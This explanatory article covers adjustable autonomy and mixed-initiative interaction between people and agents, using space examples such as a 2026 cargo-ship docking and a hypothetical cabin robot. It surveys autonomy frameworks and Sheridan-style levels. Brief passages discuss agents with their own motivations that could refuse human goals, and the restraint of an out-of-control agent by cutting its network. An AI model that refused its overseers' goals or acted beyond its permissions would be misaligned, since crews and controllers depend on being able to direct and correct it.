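# Adjustable autonomy and mixed-initiative interaction between people and agents, and their use in space operations

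## Why an agent's autonomy should be adjustable

Adjustable autonomy means changing how much a robot or computer program does on its own, and how much a person directs it, while the system is running. In mixed-initiative interaction, a closely related idea, a person and a machine decide who does what as they work, rather than following a division of labour that a designer fixed in advance. Researchers in artificial intelligence and human–computer interaction developed both ideas during the 1990s. NASA took an early interest because a spacecraft, its crew and its controllers on Earth often share a task and cannot always reach one another.

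### A docking in March 2026

A simple example is Progress MS-33 (Progress 94 in NASA's numbering), an uncrewed Russian cargo ship that reached orbit on 22 March 2026 with food, fuel and other supplies for the International Space Station. Such ships normally fly themselves all the way to the docking port, guided by a radio system called Kurs, but one of the two Kurs antennas on MS-33 failed to unfold. On launch day NASA reported that the Russian space agency would keep trying to fix the antenna, and that the cosmonaut Sergey Kud-Sverchkov would pilot the ship by remote control if the attempts failed. They failed, and according to NASA's *Cargo Headed to Station, Week Begins with Science Prep and Maintenance* (2026), the plan was then for the ship to fly itself to 200 metres from the station, where Kud-Sverchkov would take over from a control panel inside the station.

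*Progress MS-33 docks at ISS* (Zak, 2026) gives a timeline of the handover from automatic to manual control. The flight plan for 24 March had six engine burns under automatic control, the first nearly 500 kilometres from the station and the last at 600 metres. Kud-Sverchkov tested his remote controls at about 16:05 Moscow time, while the ship was still on its way. About twenty minutes later, the crew switched to manual control while the ship held its position near the station. Russian mission control watched for about four more minutes, then cleared the approach. The ship made contact at 16:40:47, about six minutes behind the original schedule. NASA's *Progress Cargo Craft Docks to Station Resupplying Crew* (2026) confirmed the manual docking.

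The fault moved only part of the job from the ship to a person. The ship kept control of the long approach, which it could still manage. Kud-Sverchkov took over for the last stretch, because the ship had lost some of the equipment it needed there, and controllers on the ground still decided whether and when to proceed. The example is modest, since engineers had built the manual fallback long before the flight and the ship had no part in deciding to use it. More ambitious systems let the machine propose or even make a change in who does what.

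An agent is a software program or robot that selects and carries out actions for or with people, such as the cargo ship on its approach. Its autonomy combines what it can do by itself with how free it is from outside control. In teleoperation, a person works the machine by hand from a distance, as Kud-Sverchkov did at the end. In supervisory control, a person sets goals and monitors the machine while it carries out the detailed actions. Telling a rover to drive straight for ten metres is close to teleoperation, while telling it to look for layers in a rock and monitoring its progress is supervisory control.

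In the late 1990s, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues at NASA's Ames and Johnson centres gave a fuller definition of adjustable autonomy. *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* requires that a system be able to move among many levels of autonomy during operation, and allows the user, another system or the autonomous system itself to make the change. The paper contrasts this with the usual arrangement, in which a user must choose to run a machine either automatically or manually. The Progress docking falls between the two, since it had only two modes but used each for a different part of the same flight.

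Mixed-initiative interaction is easiest to see in planning. In an example from Dorais and colleagues, the crew of a Mars base states its goals and preferences, and planning software drafts a schedule. The crew checks the draft for shortages and broken constraints, decides what to give up, and returns the changes for another draft. Either party can move the work along, and neither starts with the finished plan. To count as mixed-initiative, a system must meet stricter conditions concerning goals and the authority to decide.

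### Dividing the work by lists

Function allocation is an older way to decide who should do what. A designer lists the functions that a system needs and assigns each one to a person or a machine. The best-known aid dates from 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues drew up two lists for a report on air navigation and traffic control. They thought people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly and precisely, repeating routine operations, calculating, and handling many operations at once. Fitts's group was comparing people with the machines of 1951, and some entries are now out of date, most obviously pattern recognition.

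Updating the lists would not have helped with the cargo ship, because they compare people in general with machines in general. Under the lists, a precise, routine approach to a docking port is a job for the machine, which is right on an ordinary day, but they don't cover a stuck antenna on one particular ship. Handling that requires someone who can reassign the work during the flight and a person who is ready to take it over.

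Function allocation is also often based on the assumption that a machine can take over a person's activity without changing the rest of the work. David Woods and other researchers who study people working with automation call this assumption the substitution myth. Bradshaw and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small child who helps with the dishes. The adult no longer does the washing, but has to watch the child, check the plates and step in before a glass breaks. This supervision may be no less work than the washing was, and the adult cannot safely leave the kitchen just because someone else is doing the dishes.

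Similarly, automatic docking spared the station's crew from flying the ship, but two cosmonauts still had to monitor its arrival. The day before the docking, Kud-Sverchkov and his crewmate Sergei Mikaev also set up the manual controls and completed training on them. A chart that assigned "docking" to the machine would leave out all of this work.

The change can also go the other way, with a person taking over a job and the software taking on a new one. Dorais and colleagues imagine a crew member replacing a wick in a water-recycling unit, a purely manual task. The control software temporarily stops running the unit but stays active, and raises an alert if, say, the crew member removes the wick without first switching off the evaporator.

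### Distance, crew hours and broken links

Most of this would also apply in a refinery or a cockpit, but space adds some constraints that are much harder to work around. The first is the speed of light. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to travel the 384,000 kilometres to the Moon. It takes roughly 3 minutes to reach Mars when the planets are closest and about 22 when they are farthest apart. Dorais and colleagues use a Mars round trip of up to 40 minutes, which is close to the maximum of about 44.

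A driver on Earth would see a lunar rover respond about two and a half seconds after each command, which is awkward but workable at low speed. If the same driver saw a Martian rover heading for a ditch, the picture might be 20 minutes old, and the command to stop would take another 20 minutes to arrive. Dorais and colleagues conclude that driving a rover from Earth is impractical for lengthy missions, so a person or an agent on Mars has to drive it.

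Farther from Earth, people can't help quickly enough in an emergency. NASA engineers simulated a spacecraft braking into orbit around Saturn, where a radio signal takes more than an hour to reach Earth. The main engine overheated as it started its burn, and without a burn the craft would have flown past the planet. Instructions from Earth would have arrived far too late. The control software immediately shut the engine down, started a backup it had already prepared, made a new plan and carried it out once the craft had cooled. When a gyroscope then failed, the software already had a spare warmed up. The engineers had written the scenario, so the software's success is little evidence that it could handle faults nobody thought of.

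Communication links can also fail altogether. About every two years, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and mission teams stop sending commands for about two weeks. A base on Mars would have to keep its air breathable during that time, even without advice from Earth.

Crew members on site can do some of what Earth cannot, but there are few of them and their days are full. Dorais and colleagues use a NASA timeline for a crew of eight spending 600 days on the Martian surface. Each person spends 14 hours a day on activities such as sleep, meals, exercise and time off, and three on overhead such as meetings, planning and upkeep. That leaves seven hours for the work the crew came to do. The timeline includes only seven long rover expeditions in the 600 days.

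The upkeep estimate is the weakest part of this budget. The timeline allows each person one hour a day to monitor, inspect, calibrate, maintain and repair the base's systems. Dozens of people on the ground monitored a single space shuttle's systems around the clock. During a 90-day test in a sealed habitat at Johnson, four crew members each spent about an hour and a half a day on maintenance and repair, even though engineers outside helped them day and night and the habitat had only a small part of a Mars base's equipment. Dorais and colleagues also expected the first crew to have four to six people, not eight. If the base needed the same eight person-hours of upkeep a day, each member of a crew of four would have to spend two hours on it.

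These are planning figures for a mission that never flew, and the one-hour allowance was more a hope than an estimate. The direction they point in is still believable. Even in low Earth orbit, with a ground team close at hand, the seven people on the station spent part of the Monday before the Progress docking on plumbing (two of them), rerouting cables, cleaning spacesuit cooling loops and auditing stowed hardware, according to NASA.

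A Mars base would also be harder to run than a collection of separate machines, because everything would draw on the same limited energy. At home, a person can switch on the water heater without thinking about the furnace, but on Mars, one machine may use power that another will need that night. Software is well suited to keeping track of these consequences, and Dorais and colleagues did not want crew members to have to work them out every time they touched a switch.

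### Why not hand everything over

Although all of this favours machines that can run alone for long periods, Dorais and colleagues did not want full autonomy to be the only mode. Some of their reasons are mundane. A crew has to take a system out of automatic control to calibrate or repair it. Some life-support equipment lacked reliable built-in sensors, so a person would have to take samples and adjust the controls by hand.

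In their rover example, nobody needs to drive over long stretches of safe, dull ground. When the rover reaches a treacherous or scientifically promising place, a person may want to drive, or may want to control only the camera while the rover keeps driving itself. If a crew member does take direct control, the software should still prevent accidents such as tipping the vehicle over or draining the batteries until the radio fails. The aim, in their words, is to "maximize the capability but minimize the necessity of human interaction".

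They also argue that a designer who wants a rover to cope with everything must use much of the development time, and much of the rover's computing power, on situations it will probably never meet. It is simpler to build a rover that can call on a person for help. This argument is weaker than it was in the late 1990s, because software now copes with far more unforeseen situations. It also depends on help being close enough to be useful. An agent on Mars can wait for an answer from a crew member in the next room, but if it calls Earth, it must keep itself safe for 40 minutes before the answer arrives. Even the crew member in the next room has to find out what is going on before taking over, so Dorais and colleagues wanted displays that a supervisor could understand at a glance without having watched them all day.

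### Where the framework came from

By the end of the 1990s, two lines of research had arrived at much the same problem, one of them from planning and interface design. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a 1999 feature in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, reviewed several years of public argument between people who wanted software agents to automate users' needs completely and people who wanted users to stay in control through graphical interfaces. It proposed mixed-initiative work as a more productive way to frame the debate. Planning researchers had already been working on mixed-initiative systems for some years, and Dorais and colleagues took their definition of "mixed-initiative" from a 1994 paper by James Allen.

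The other line of work came from control engineering, much of it at NASA. Engineers there had built Remote Agent, a program that plans a spacecraft's activities, carries them out and diagnoses faults. For the probe Deep Space 1, they gave it several settings, from following command sequences written entirely on the ground to operating with no ground contact. In 1997, a second system at NASA's Johnson Space Center, called 3T, managed the flow of gases between a crew chamber, a plant chamber and a waste incinerator while four people lived sealed in the crew chamber for 91 days. Papers at AAAI's 1999 symposium *Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* dealt with refineries, factory cells and route advice for drivers as well as telescope operations.

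Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida brought these lines of work together in a collaboration with NASA Ames. IHMC had software for setting and enforcing rules on what agents may do, and the Ames group had methods for studying and simulating how crews actually work. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, a later paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, lists adjustable autonomy and mixed-initiative interaction alongside function allocation and supervisory control as attempts to get people and machines to cooperate more like a team. The collaboration's framework, published in 2003 and 2004, begins by splitting autonomy into two dimensions, self-sufficiency and self-directedness.

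## Two dimensions of autonomy and four ways to adjust it

In everyday speech, people use "autonomy" to mean both self-sufficiency and self-directedness. A student who copes alone in a first flat is self-sufficient, while a region that makes its own laws is self-directed, even if it buys all its electricity from a neighbour.

In a 2004 chapter, Bradshaw and colleagues call self-sufficiency the descriptive dimension of autonomy, because it describes what an actor can do in a given situation. They call self-directedness the prescriptive dimension, because it concerns what the rules in force allow or require the actor to do. The two can change separately. On the Progress cargo ship, the stuck antenna changed self-sufficiency, and the crew's later switch to manual control changed self-directedness.

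### Seven sets of actions

Bradshaw and colleagues define the two dimensions more precisely by sorting actions into sets. The widest set, the potential actions, contains every action the system has a name for, in any situation. Rules can govern only these actions, because a rule can't refer to an action that has no name. The possible actions are the potential actions that somebody could carry out in the present situation. For example, floating through a hatch is not a possible action while the hatch is shut.

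An actor can usually perform only some of the possible actions. Which actions it can perform depends on its abilities, such as knowledge and skill, and on conditions, such as having the right resources. Two actors may be able to do together what neither could do alone.

The sets described so far concern only what can happen. On the prescriptive dimension, permitted actions are those the rules allow an actor to take, and obligated actions are those the rules require it to take. Bradshaw and colleagues express these rules as policies, which people can change without rewriting the agent.

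Two more sets combine the dimensions. The symbol ∩ stands for the actions that two sets have in common:

available = possible ∩ permitted

achievable = available ∩ performable

Bradshaw and colleagues give the formula for available actions. The formula for achievable actions is a reconstruction, since they describe achievable actions only as the available actions that a particular actor can carry out.

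Neither formula includes obligated actions. A rule can require an agent to do something that it cannot do or that another rule forbids. Bradshaw and colleagues treat this as a fault to correct, so that an agent's obligations stay within its permissions, its capabilities and what the situation makes possible.

### A robot in the cabin

One of their examples is a flying robot that patrols the corridors of a space station, looking for problems with the air. It also carries a barcode reader that it does not yet use. At the time, NASA was developing a small flying robot for station cabins, called the Personal Satellite Assistant. The table below adds to the example ten actions from one afternoon. The entries and all the counts based on them are illustrative.

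| Action | Possible now? | Can the robot perform it? | Do the rules permit it? | Do the rules require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol the modules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sample the air | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report bad air to the crew | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Photograph a panel | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Take a barcode inventory | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Close a ventilation valve by radio | Yes | Yes | No | No |
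| Carry a tool to a crew member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Replace an air filter | Yes | No | No | No |
| Send live video to Earth | No | No | Yes | No |
| Inspect the docked cargo ship | No | No | No | No |

Live video is impossible because the station's network is too slow that afternoon. Nobody can inspect the cargo ship because its hatch is shut. The robot cannot carry a tool or replace a filter because it has no gripper, but a crew member could do both.

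That makes ten potential actions, of which eight are possible and the robot can perform six. The rules also permit six, but not the same six. Only five of the permitted actions are possible, and these are the available actions. The robot cannot do one of these, carrying a tool, which leaves four achievable actions: patrolling, sampling, reporting and photographing. Three of the four are obligatory.

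At the limit of one dimension, an actor has absolute freedom, with no rules restricting it and no obligations. The robot could then achieve all six of its performable actions, including closing the valve, but it still could not pick up a wrench. At the limit of the other dimension, an actor has absolute capability and can perform every possible action. Under the present rules, such a robot could achieve only the five available actions.

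A robot with absolute autonomy would have absolute freedom and absolute capability, so it could perform all eight possible actions. It still could not enter the cargo ship, because that is not one of them. No real agent comes near this limit, and no space station operator would want one that did. The idea is useful mainly because it distinguishes the complaint that a robot has too little freedom from the similar-sounding complaint that it has too little capability.

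### Four adjustments

Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish four kinds of adjustment, which change permissions, obligations, possibilities or capabilities. Each kind corrects a different mismatch between the sets. The next table shows one change of each kind to the robot, with the changes accumulating from left to right.

| Set | Start | Permit inventories | Require inventories | Repair the network | Fit a gripper |
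|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Possible | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Performable | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Permitted | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Available | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Achievable | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Obligated | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

#### Permissions

Permissions are often the easiest thing to adjust, because someone can change a rule without changing the machine. At first, the robot can read barcodes but may not take inventories, so an ability goes unused. Permitting inventories adds one action to the permitted, available and achievable sets, which makes the robot more self-directed but no more self-sufficient.

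Permissions can also be too wide. The robot is permitted to carry tools but has no way to hold them, so it could waste time trying. If the crew withdraws this permission, the permitted and available sets each lose an action, but the achievable set stays the same because the robot could never carry tools. Bradshaw and colleagues would also narrow the permissions of a robot that keeps relying on a faulty sensor, or of an agent that takes too long to decide or act. In general, they want to avoid permitting an agent to do more than it is likely to achieve.

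Widening a robot's permissions is risky because someone may have overestimated what it can do. Narrowing them returns work to people and may also conflict with the robot's obligations. For example, if the robot's air sensor fails and the crew forbids the robot to use it, the robot is still required to sample the air. Someone then has to waive that requirement and find another way to check the air.

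#### Obligations

An agent with spare capacity can take on more duties, up to the limit of what it can achieve. Once the robot is permitted to take inventories, the crew can require one every afternoon. The robot is then slightly less free, because it may no longer skip the inventory, but its abilities and the actions it is permitted to take stay the same.

Bradshaw and colleagues also mention obligations to report status often or to get a person's approval before acting. These make an agent easier to work with, but they take up the time of whoever reads the reports and answers the requests. On a station where the crew has little time to spare, an hourly message that nothing has happened might not be worth the time it takes to read.

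The opposite mismatch is an agent with too many duties. If the robot cannot finish both the patrol and the inventory before its battery runs low, somebody can give the inventory to another actor, move the deadline or drop the task. Sometimes the agent itself may have to break a commitment to do something more important.

#### Possibilities

Sometimes an agent is able and permitted to act, but its surroundings prevent it. For example, a robot may have a working camera and permission to send live video, but the network may be too slow to carry it. A crew member could replace the slow access point with a faster one. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that a mobile program, which can move between computers, might instead switch to a better-connected machine.

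In the table, this one repair adds an action to the possible, performable, available and achievable sets. Opening the cargo ship's hatch would make an inspection possible and performable, but the robot still would not have permission to do it, so the available and achievable sets would not grow. To get the inspection done, someone would also have to change a rule.

Narrowing the possibilities is a forceful way to restrain an agent that has got out of control. Cutting its network connection, for example, stops it from sending anything, whether or not it would have followed a rule against doing so. But the robot might need the same connection to report bad air, and other machines may depend on it too. Widening the possibilities takes hardware, repair time or bandwidth that somebody else was using.

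#### Capabilities

If the rules and the surroundings both allow an action but the robot still cannot do it, the robot needs a new ability or a partner. For example, the robot already has permission to carry tools, so fitting a gripper would immediately enlarge the achievable set. Under the original rules, that permission looked like a mistake to correct by withdrawing it, because the robot had no gripper. Fitting one also removes the mismatch between what the robot is permitted to do and what it is able to do.

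An agent can often extend its capabilities more quickly by working with a partner. Bradshaw and colleagues count access to other actors as such an extension, since the agent can delegate or share a task. For example, the robot might find a loose filter with its camera and ask a crew member to replace it. Bradshaw and colleagues also note that relieving an agent of one duty can free resources it needs for another.

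New equipment is the slowest of these remedies on a space station because it has to be designed, tested and delivered. Help from a partner is easier to arrange but takes up the partner's time and attention. If a crew needs to restrict a robot that keeps dropping tools, withdrawing its permission to handle them usually makes more sense than removing its gripper, because it is easier to reverse.

### Why "more autonomy" is not one quantity

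Bradshaw and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy varies along two dimensions rather than one. An agent can gain autonomy on one dimension while losing it on the other, and even a change on one dimension may not clearly increase or decrease its autonomy.

Suppose the crew lets the robot close the ventilation valve but requires it to ask a crew member every time. The robot can now achieve something it could not before, but it also has a new obligation, so neither "more autonomy" nor "less autonomy" fully describes the change.

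If one robot can achieve everything that another can and more, we can say its achievable set is larger. But suppose the crew withdraws permission to photograph panels and grants permission to take inventories instead. The robot still has four achievable actions, and neither the old set nor the new one contains the other. Containment is therefore only a partial order, which means it ranks some pairs of sets but not others.

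Counting actions does not solve this problem, because the counts depend on how finely a designer divides them. If "photograph a panel" became twenty actions, one for each panel, the robot would appear to have gained nineteen actions without having changed. The counts also give closing a valve the same weight as taking a picture, even though closing a valve could leave someone short of air.

Bradshaw and colleagues see people as balancing convenience against comfort when they set an agent's autonomy. Convenience is the appeal of handing over as much work as possible. Comfort is the assurance of keeping any task that a person does not trust the agent to do well enough. A crew member with three inventories to finish before dinner is inclined to hand them to the robot, but one who has watched it misread labels all week may prefer to count the boxes by hand.

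The right balance can therefore change even if the robot doesn't, because trust changes with experience. *Autonomy*, by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, compares this to training an employee. The employer supervises some or all of a new task, the two exchange information, and the employee asks for help with problems. As trust grows, the employer supervises less. In the cabin, the crew might check the robot's first few inventories by hand and then only spot-check later ones.

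### Autonomy as having goals of one's own

Luck and colleagues discuss adjustable autonomy, but they define autonomy quite differently. They consider an actor autonomous if it generates its own goals. They set aside the possibility that goal generation comes in degrees, so under their definition an actor is either autonomous or not.

Their scheme has four nested categories. Everything is an entity, an entity that can do something is an object, an object with a goal is an agent, and an agent with motivations is an autonomous agent. They use "agent" far more broadly than Bradshaw and colleagues do. For example, a knife is an object because it can cut, and it counts as a person's agent while that person is cutting a steak with it, because it serves their goal.

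A motivation is a lasting preference or drive that produces goals. Greed, for example, is a motivation, and robbing a bank is a goal it might produce. In this model, each motivation has a kind, a number for its strength, and a marker that shows whether the strength is fixed or can vary. Hunger varies, growing when an agent goes without food and shrinking when it eats. The agent may act on its strongest motivation, or on any that passes a threshold. It then searches its store of known goals and picks the one that would best satisfy its motivations.

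They put the origin of goals at the centre because a chain of agents taking goals from one another has to begin with an actor that makes its own. If an agent is something that serves a goal, and it got that goal from another agent, then the other agent's goal needs a source too. In the cabin, the actor that begins the chain is presumably a person who wants to know where the spare filters are, and the robot takes on that person's goal.

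By this definition, the cabin robot as described is not autonomous at any point in the tables. Letting it take inventories, repairing the network and fitting a gripper all leave it serving other people's goals. The definition cannot describe the differences a crew cares about when deciding what to let the robot do.

It might also be too easy to satisfy. Suppose an engineer gives the robot a variable called "hunger" that rises as the battery drains, and the robot adopts the goal of recharging once the variable passes 0.8. That looks like a motivation as Luck and colleagues define it, but a battery gauge with a threshold would behave in much the same way, and few people would say that the robot had become a different kind of thing.

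Still, the definition captures a difference that the sets of actions can miss. Two robots may have the same achievable actions even if one takes an inventory because the crew asked for it and the other because it decided the shelves needed checking. A designer could record this difference in Bradshaw and colleagues' scheme by adding an eleventh action, "choose the next task", and setting a permission for it, but the scheme doesn't require designers to consider this.

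The definition also makes the distinction between autonomy and independence clearer. Someone who asks a colleague for help with a paper depends on that colleague but still sets their own goals. Luck and colleagues add that an autonomous agent can choose to submit to someone else's authority if this serves its interests, as people do when they defer to an expert. By the same reasoning, it can refuse, whereas an agent without motivations cannot choose whether to accept the goals that people give it.

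A space-station robot that took inventories only when it saw some advantage in doing so would be a nuisance, and it would be dangerous if it sampled the air on the same basis. Under Luck and colleagues' strict definition of autonomy, nobody can control it from outside, so designers would have to guide an agent through the motivations they build into it. They warn that such autonomy could be very dangerous in the control of tanks or missiles, and they urge extreme caution in any safety-critical setting. For practical work, they accept independence as a useful approximation of autonomy, partly because independence comes in degrees.

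The phrase "absolute autonomy" also has different meanings. Bradshaw and colleagues use it for an extreme of freedom and capability that no agent reaches. Luck and colleagues call autonomy absolute because an agent either generates its own goals or does not. Hexmoor (2002), in *A model of absolute autonomy and power*, uses the phrase for an agent's liberty over its own preferences.

### Autonomy as independence from someone

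Brainov and Hexmoor, whose work Luck and colleagues summarise, treat autonomy as relative and distinguish between an agent's autonomy with respect to its user, its environment and its group. Autonomy from the environment varies with how predictable the environment is, and autonomy from the group depends on how free the agent is from interference by others. Researchers can measure and adjust each kind.

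According to the same summary, Barber and Martin measure autonomy by an agent's share in making decisions. An agent that decides alone has complete autonomy, and one that only follows commands has none. The more agents share a decision, the less autonomy each has. On a simple reading, if the robot and two crew members had an equal say in where to patrol, the robot would have a third of the autonomy over that decision.

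These measures show whom the robot is independent of, which the sets do not. The robot might patrol for a week without instructions from the crew while receiving a new route from ground controllers every morning. It would then be autonomous from the crew but not from the ground. The table of actions shows that the robot may patrol, but not who can give it orders about patrolling.

However, independence alone is a poor measure of what an agent can accomplish. A robot that only samples the air could run for months without help, while one that inspects, photographs and takes inventories might need advice twice a day. The first robot is more independent, but the second may be far more useful because of the actions it can perform.

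Falcone and Castelfranchi's account is the closest to that of Bradshaw and colleagues. They distinguish autonomy from the environment, from other actors, and with respect to norms. The last is deontic autonomy, where "deontic" means concerning duty and permission. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) had already argued that autonomy is a relation, and had divided social autonomy into executive autonomy, which concerns the means to a goal, and motivational autonomy, which concerns the goal itself. If the crew asks for an inventory and lets the robot choose its route, the robot has executive autonomy over the inventory but did not choose the goal.

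Castelfranchi (2011) described autonomy as a relation. An actor is autonomous from a particular thing or person, in a given context and with respect to a goal. A claim that a robot is autonomous therefore needs all three details before anyone can check it, as in "The robot is autonomous from the crew, for taking inventories, while the network is working."

Much of this fits the two dimensions. Independence, in the sense of not needing others' resources or help, corresponds to self-sufficiency. The autonomy an actor has when delegated a task corresponds to self-directedness, and deontic autonomy covers permissions and obligations. Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* also proposed analysing adjustments of autonomy by how much one actor delegates to another and how much help it gives.

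Autonomy from the environment is the poorest match. For Bradshaw and colleagues, the environment matters because it makes some actions possible and others impossible. Castelfranchi was also concerned with where behaviour comes from. For him, an agent is autonomous from its environment when it acts on its own interpretation of events and its expectations, rather than simply reacting to a stimulus. One robot might start a fan when a sensor reading passes a limit, while another starts it early because it expects four people to exercise in the module. Both might have the same set of possible actions, but only the second has much autonomy from its environment in Castelfranchi's sense.

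Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, add that belonging to a group can both limit an agent's autonomy and increase it, because the group provides powers and resources. This supports the case against placing autonomy on a single scale. A robot that joins the crew's daily schedule can no longer move around at any time, but the crew can open hatches and change filters for it.

Later work has continued to define autonomy by both what an agent can do and its relations to others. *Autonomy Reconsidered* (Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, 2021) found this pattern in many of the definitions it reviewed. One, by Harbers, Peeters and Neerincx, combines the time between interactions with how obedient and how informative the robot is. Under that definition, the cabin robot's duty to report bad air would count towards its informativeness, whereas in the sets it is another obligated action.

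The sets are the most practical of these accounts for someone who has to change a robot's behavior quickly, because they show which rule, resource or ability limits it. The relational accounts fill a gap by specifying whose control the robot is free from. The origin of a robot's goals would matter much more for one that could choose its own projects than it does for one that patrols a corridor.

### What counts as a good adjustment

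Bradshaw and colleagues explain what someone can adjust and which mismatches call for adjustment, but they leave open how to judge whether an adjustment was good. An adjustment can be a mistake even if it increases the number of actions the robot can achieve. For example, permitting inventories takes the robot from four achievable actions to five, but the extra work might drain the battery before the evening patrol, or the robot's fans might wake a sleeping crew member.

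A fuller judgement would need the value of each action, the chance that the robot succeeds at it, and the harm if it fails. It would also need to account for the effort of making the change, since somebody must notice the mismatch, decide what to do and make sure everyone affected knows. The seven sets contain none of these quantities. For instance, an action in them is either performable or not, although a robot might read nine labels out of ten.

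Goodrich and colleagues offer one possible measure. They define an agent's autonomy as the set of algorithms it can perform, and from this they derive its potential for behaviour and for success. They use the term "fulfilment" for how well the agent achieves that potential. Measuring fulfilment could reveal that a robot's abilities were going unused, but it would not by itself show whether using them helped the crew.

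Luck and colleagues thought that perhaps the main immediate difficulty with adjustable autonomy was recognising when an adjustment is necessary. They asked whether something should monitor an agent's performance, how often it should check, and whether the agent should decide when to give up its independence and seek help. Frequent checks would catch a failing barcode reader sooner, but they would also take up some of the time the robot was supposed to save.

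## Practical axes and numbered scales of autonomy

Someone who notices that an agent needs adjusting still has to decide which setting to change. Engineers usually describe these settings in practical terms, such as how long a probe may run without contact, rather than as sets of actions. Alternatively, they give the whole system a level on a numbered scale.

In a 2003 report on space operations, Bradshaw and colleagues listed five axes along which people can adjust an agent, and credited them to a 1999 paper by Dorais's group. The earlier Mars paper by Dorais and colleagues includes all of these axes except the one about interrupting people.

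### Five practical axes

One axis is the complexity of the tasks an agent may take on. Between full ground control and full autonomy, the design of Deep Space 1 let controllers send conditional commands, and the onboard software would handle faults during execution. At the most autonomous setting, Remote Agent wrote its own plans on board as needed.

A second axis is which functions may run autonomously. Dorais and colleagues describe IpexT, a prototype for managing satellite communications in a crisis. It normally ran by itself, but an operator could take over aiming a satellite's beam, allocating bandwidth to a region, or setting the priority and quality of a single call.

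People can also adjust when an agent overrides manual control. For example, an agent controlling a telescope in orbit might reject a command that would point its optics at the Sun. Letting the agent reject more kinds of commands protects the telescope from more mistakes, but it also makes the agent more likely to reject a valid command, perhaps during an unrepeatable observation.

The easiest axis to measure is how long an agent runs alone. Before Deep Space 1's launch, NASA planned to put Remote Agent in charge for one period of 12 hours and another of six days. But a long run can be undemanding, as when a cabin robot only samples the air.

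The remaining axis is when an agent may or must interrupt a person. In the Mars-base scenario of Dorais and colleagues, a robot moves through the plant chamber, photographing each tray and taking sensor readings. It alerts the crew to anything abnormal and puts the rest in a report for them to read later in the day. At night, the crew might let it wake them for a fire but not for a tray of wilting wheat.

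Most of these axes combine self-sufficiency and self-directedness. For example, how long a probe runs alone depends both on how long it can operate without help and on how long its controllers allow. A change on one axis may require a change on another. If controllers extend a run to include a period without radio contact, they can't help with a fault during that period, so they may have to let the probe repair more things by itself.

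### A single scale for who decides

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Goodrich and Schultz (2007), in *Human–Robot Interaction*, call Sheridan's scale the best and most widely cited description of levels of autonomy. They give it in this form, slightly reworded here:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
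| 1 | Gives no help, so the person does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, then informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, then informs the person only if it decides to |
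| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

If a piece of debris is heading for a satellite, software at level 4 recommends an engine burn to avoid it. At level 5, the software makes the burn once a controller agrees, and at level 6, it makes the burn unless a controller objects in time. At level 7, it makes the burn and the controller finds out afterwards.

The levels form a single scale but measure several things. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees, while levels 5 and 6 differ in how the person gives or withholds consent. From level 7 upwards, the computer can act without consent, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards. The scale covers approval and reporting in some detail, but leaves out how hard the task is and how long the computer works alone.

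Distance can also change a spacecraft's effective level of autonomy. A ten-minute veto window might work well for a satellite near Earth. But if a Mars orbiter's signals took 20 minutes to arrive, its controllers would first hear about a planned burn ten minutes after the window had closed, so an orbiter designed for level 6 would effectively operate at level 7.

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the scale by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer sets a level of automation for each stage, so a system has a profile of four levels rather than a single number. In the debris example, software might gather the tracking data, calculate the risk of a collision and fire the engine, while a person chooses the burn. A system that chose the burn itself but needed a person to read the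 instruments would have a very different profile, even if its average level were the same.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose these levels by first considering how each would affect the people involved, then how reliable the automation was and how serious its mistakes would be. Their model separates the stages of a task, but it doesn't combine different tasks into an overall rating. A spacecraft that avoids debris, takes pictures and manages its batteries would need three profiles, one for each task.

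Space roboticists Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues had already described a shorter scale in their 1997 paper *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction*. It has five kinds of control for robots working with people, running from teleoperation, through guided, traded and supervisory control, to teaming. In guided control, a person leads the robot through the task while it handles details such as avoiding obstacles. In traded control, the robot does most of the task alone, but a person takes over completely for a difficult part and then hands control back.

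Each kind of control also has the person act on a particular part of the robot's software. A teammate gives the robot goals, a supervisor rearranges its tasks, a guide controls it through its individual skills, and a teleoperator drives the motors directly. This makes the scale useful to programmers, but the steps are not evenly spaced. Kortenkamp and colleagues describe traded control, the middle step, as a mixture of the steps on either side.

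### Scales with several axes and scales for spacecraft

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) takes in more of a vehicle's circumstances by rating it on three axes: mission complexity, environmental difficulty and independence from people. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) reproduces the ALFUS summary table and notes that the scheme was designed mainly for ground, sea and air vehicles.

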